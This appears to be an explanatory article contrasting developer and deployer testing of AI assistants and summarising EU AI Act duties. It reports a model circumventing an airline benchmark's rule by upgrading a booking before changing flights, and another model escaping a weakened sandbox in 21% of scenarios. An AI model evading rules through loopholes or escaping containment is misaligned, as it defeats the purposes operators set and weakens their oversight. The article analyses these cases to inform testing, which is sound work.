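### How the two kinds of testing differ

| | Anthropic, as developer | The online shop, as deployer |
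|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model, with and without safeguards, including variants with less safety training | The assistant, with its prompt, help pages, refund function and filters |
| Access | The model's weights, internal activity, training data and written reasoning | Messages, tool calls, and the shop's own databases and software |
| Question asked | Could this model help cause a catastrophe, and does it tend to act against people's wishes? | Does this assistant give correct answers and follow the shop's rules? |
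| Test data | Simulated scenarios, benchmarks, and records of training and staff use | Past conversations, complaints, and requests written around the shop's policies |
| Threshold for action | A capability level such as CB-2, or a rise in assessed risk, calls for stronger safeguards or a delay | A fault rate or possible loss that the shop will not accept |
| What is published | A long system card and a partly redacted risk report | Usually nothing |

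As the developer, Anthropic can suppress the model's awareness of tests and inspect its training data, which the shop cannot do. But the shop knows which refunds are allowed and can check whether a customer received one, while Anthropic has to test behaviour that matters across millions of different uses.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A model can do well in a developer's alignment assessment and still get around a company's rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the model as broadly well-aligned. But in a benchmark simulating airline customer service, it got around a ban on changing basic economy bookings. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model first upgraded the customer to a better cabin, then changed the flights, which the rules for that cabin allowed.

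The benchmark treats refusal as the correct response, so it marked the case as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate. Whether it is a fault depends on why the airline has the rule. If the aim is to make customers pay more for flexibility, the upgrade may achieve it. If the aim is to stop holders of the cheapest tickets from changing flights at all, the model has followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that more explicit wording stopped the behaviour. An airline would have to find this gap itself, since only the airline knows what it meant the rule to do.

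A model can also do badly in a developer's test and still suit a particular job. Mythos 5.1 went outside the weakened sandbox in 21% of scenarios, a poor result for a model that might run code on a company's network. Fable 5.1 has the same weights. Yet a shop that used Fable 5.1 to answer questions and call one refund function might find no faults in 1,000 test conversations, because the assistant would have no files to search and no credentials to use. The shop could reasonably use it for that job. If the shop later let the assistant run code to analyse sales, the sandbox result would become relevant, and the 1,000 conversations would be little evidence about the new risk.

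### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also separates these responsibilities. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. For Claude models in the European Economic Area, that is Anthropic Ireland. A company that builds an application around someone else's model and offers it under its own name is the provider of that application. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, so three companies may have duties for one product.

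The strictest rules for applications cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions in regulated products. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

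| Role | Main duties related to testing | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and its test results; give companies that build on it the information they need | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, such as the most powerful ones | Also run evaluations, including adversarial tests; reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | The same dates |
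| Provider of a high-risk system | Test the system against defined measures before release; manage its risks; design it for record-keeping and human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions for use; assign competent people to oversee it; check the input data it controls; monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

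Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the rules for general-purpose models, and Anthropic uses an internal framework to document how it follows the code.

Suppose a software company builds a tool on Claude to rank job applicants, and a hospital uses it to hire nurses. Anthropic must evaluate the model. The software company must test the ranking tool, including for bias that could lead to discrimination. The hospital must have someone able to oversee the rankings. If it has reason to think the rankings put people's rights at risk, it must also stop using the tool until the problem is resolved and inform the software company. It does not have to repeat either set of tests.

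The hospital could take on the software company's duties if it sold the tool under its own name or substantially modified it. It could also become a provider by turning an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool, because the new purpose would make the system high-risk. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified model.

The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require most of the tests described here. The shop would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, and it would remain responsible under other laws for what the assistant promises them.
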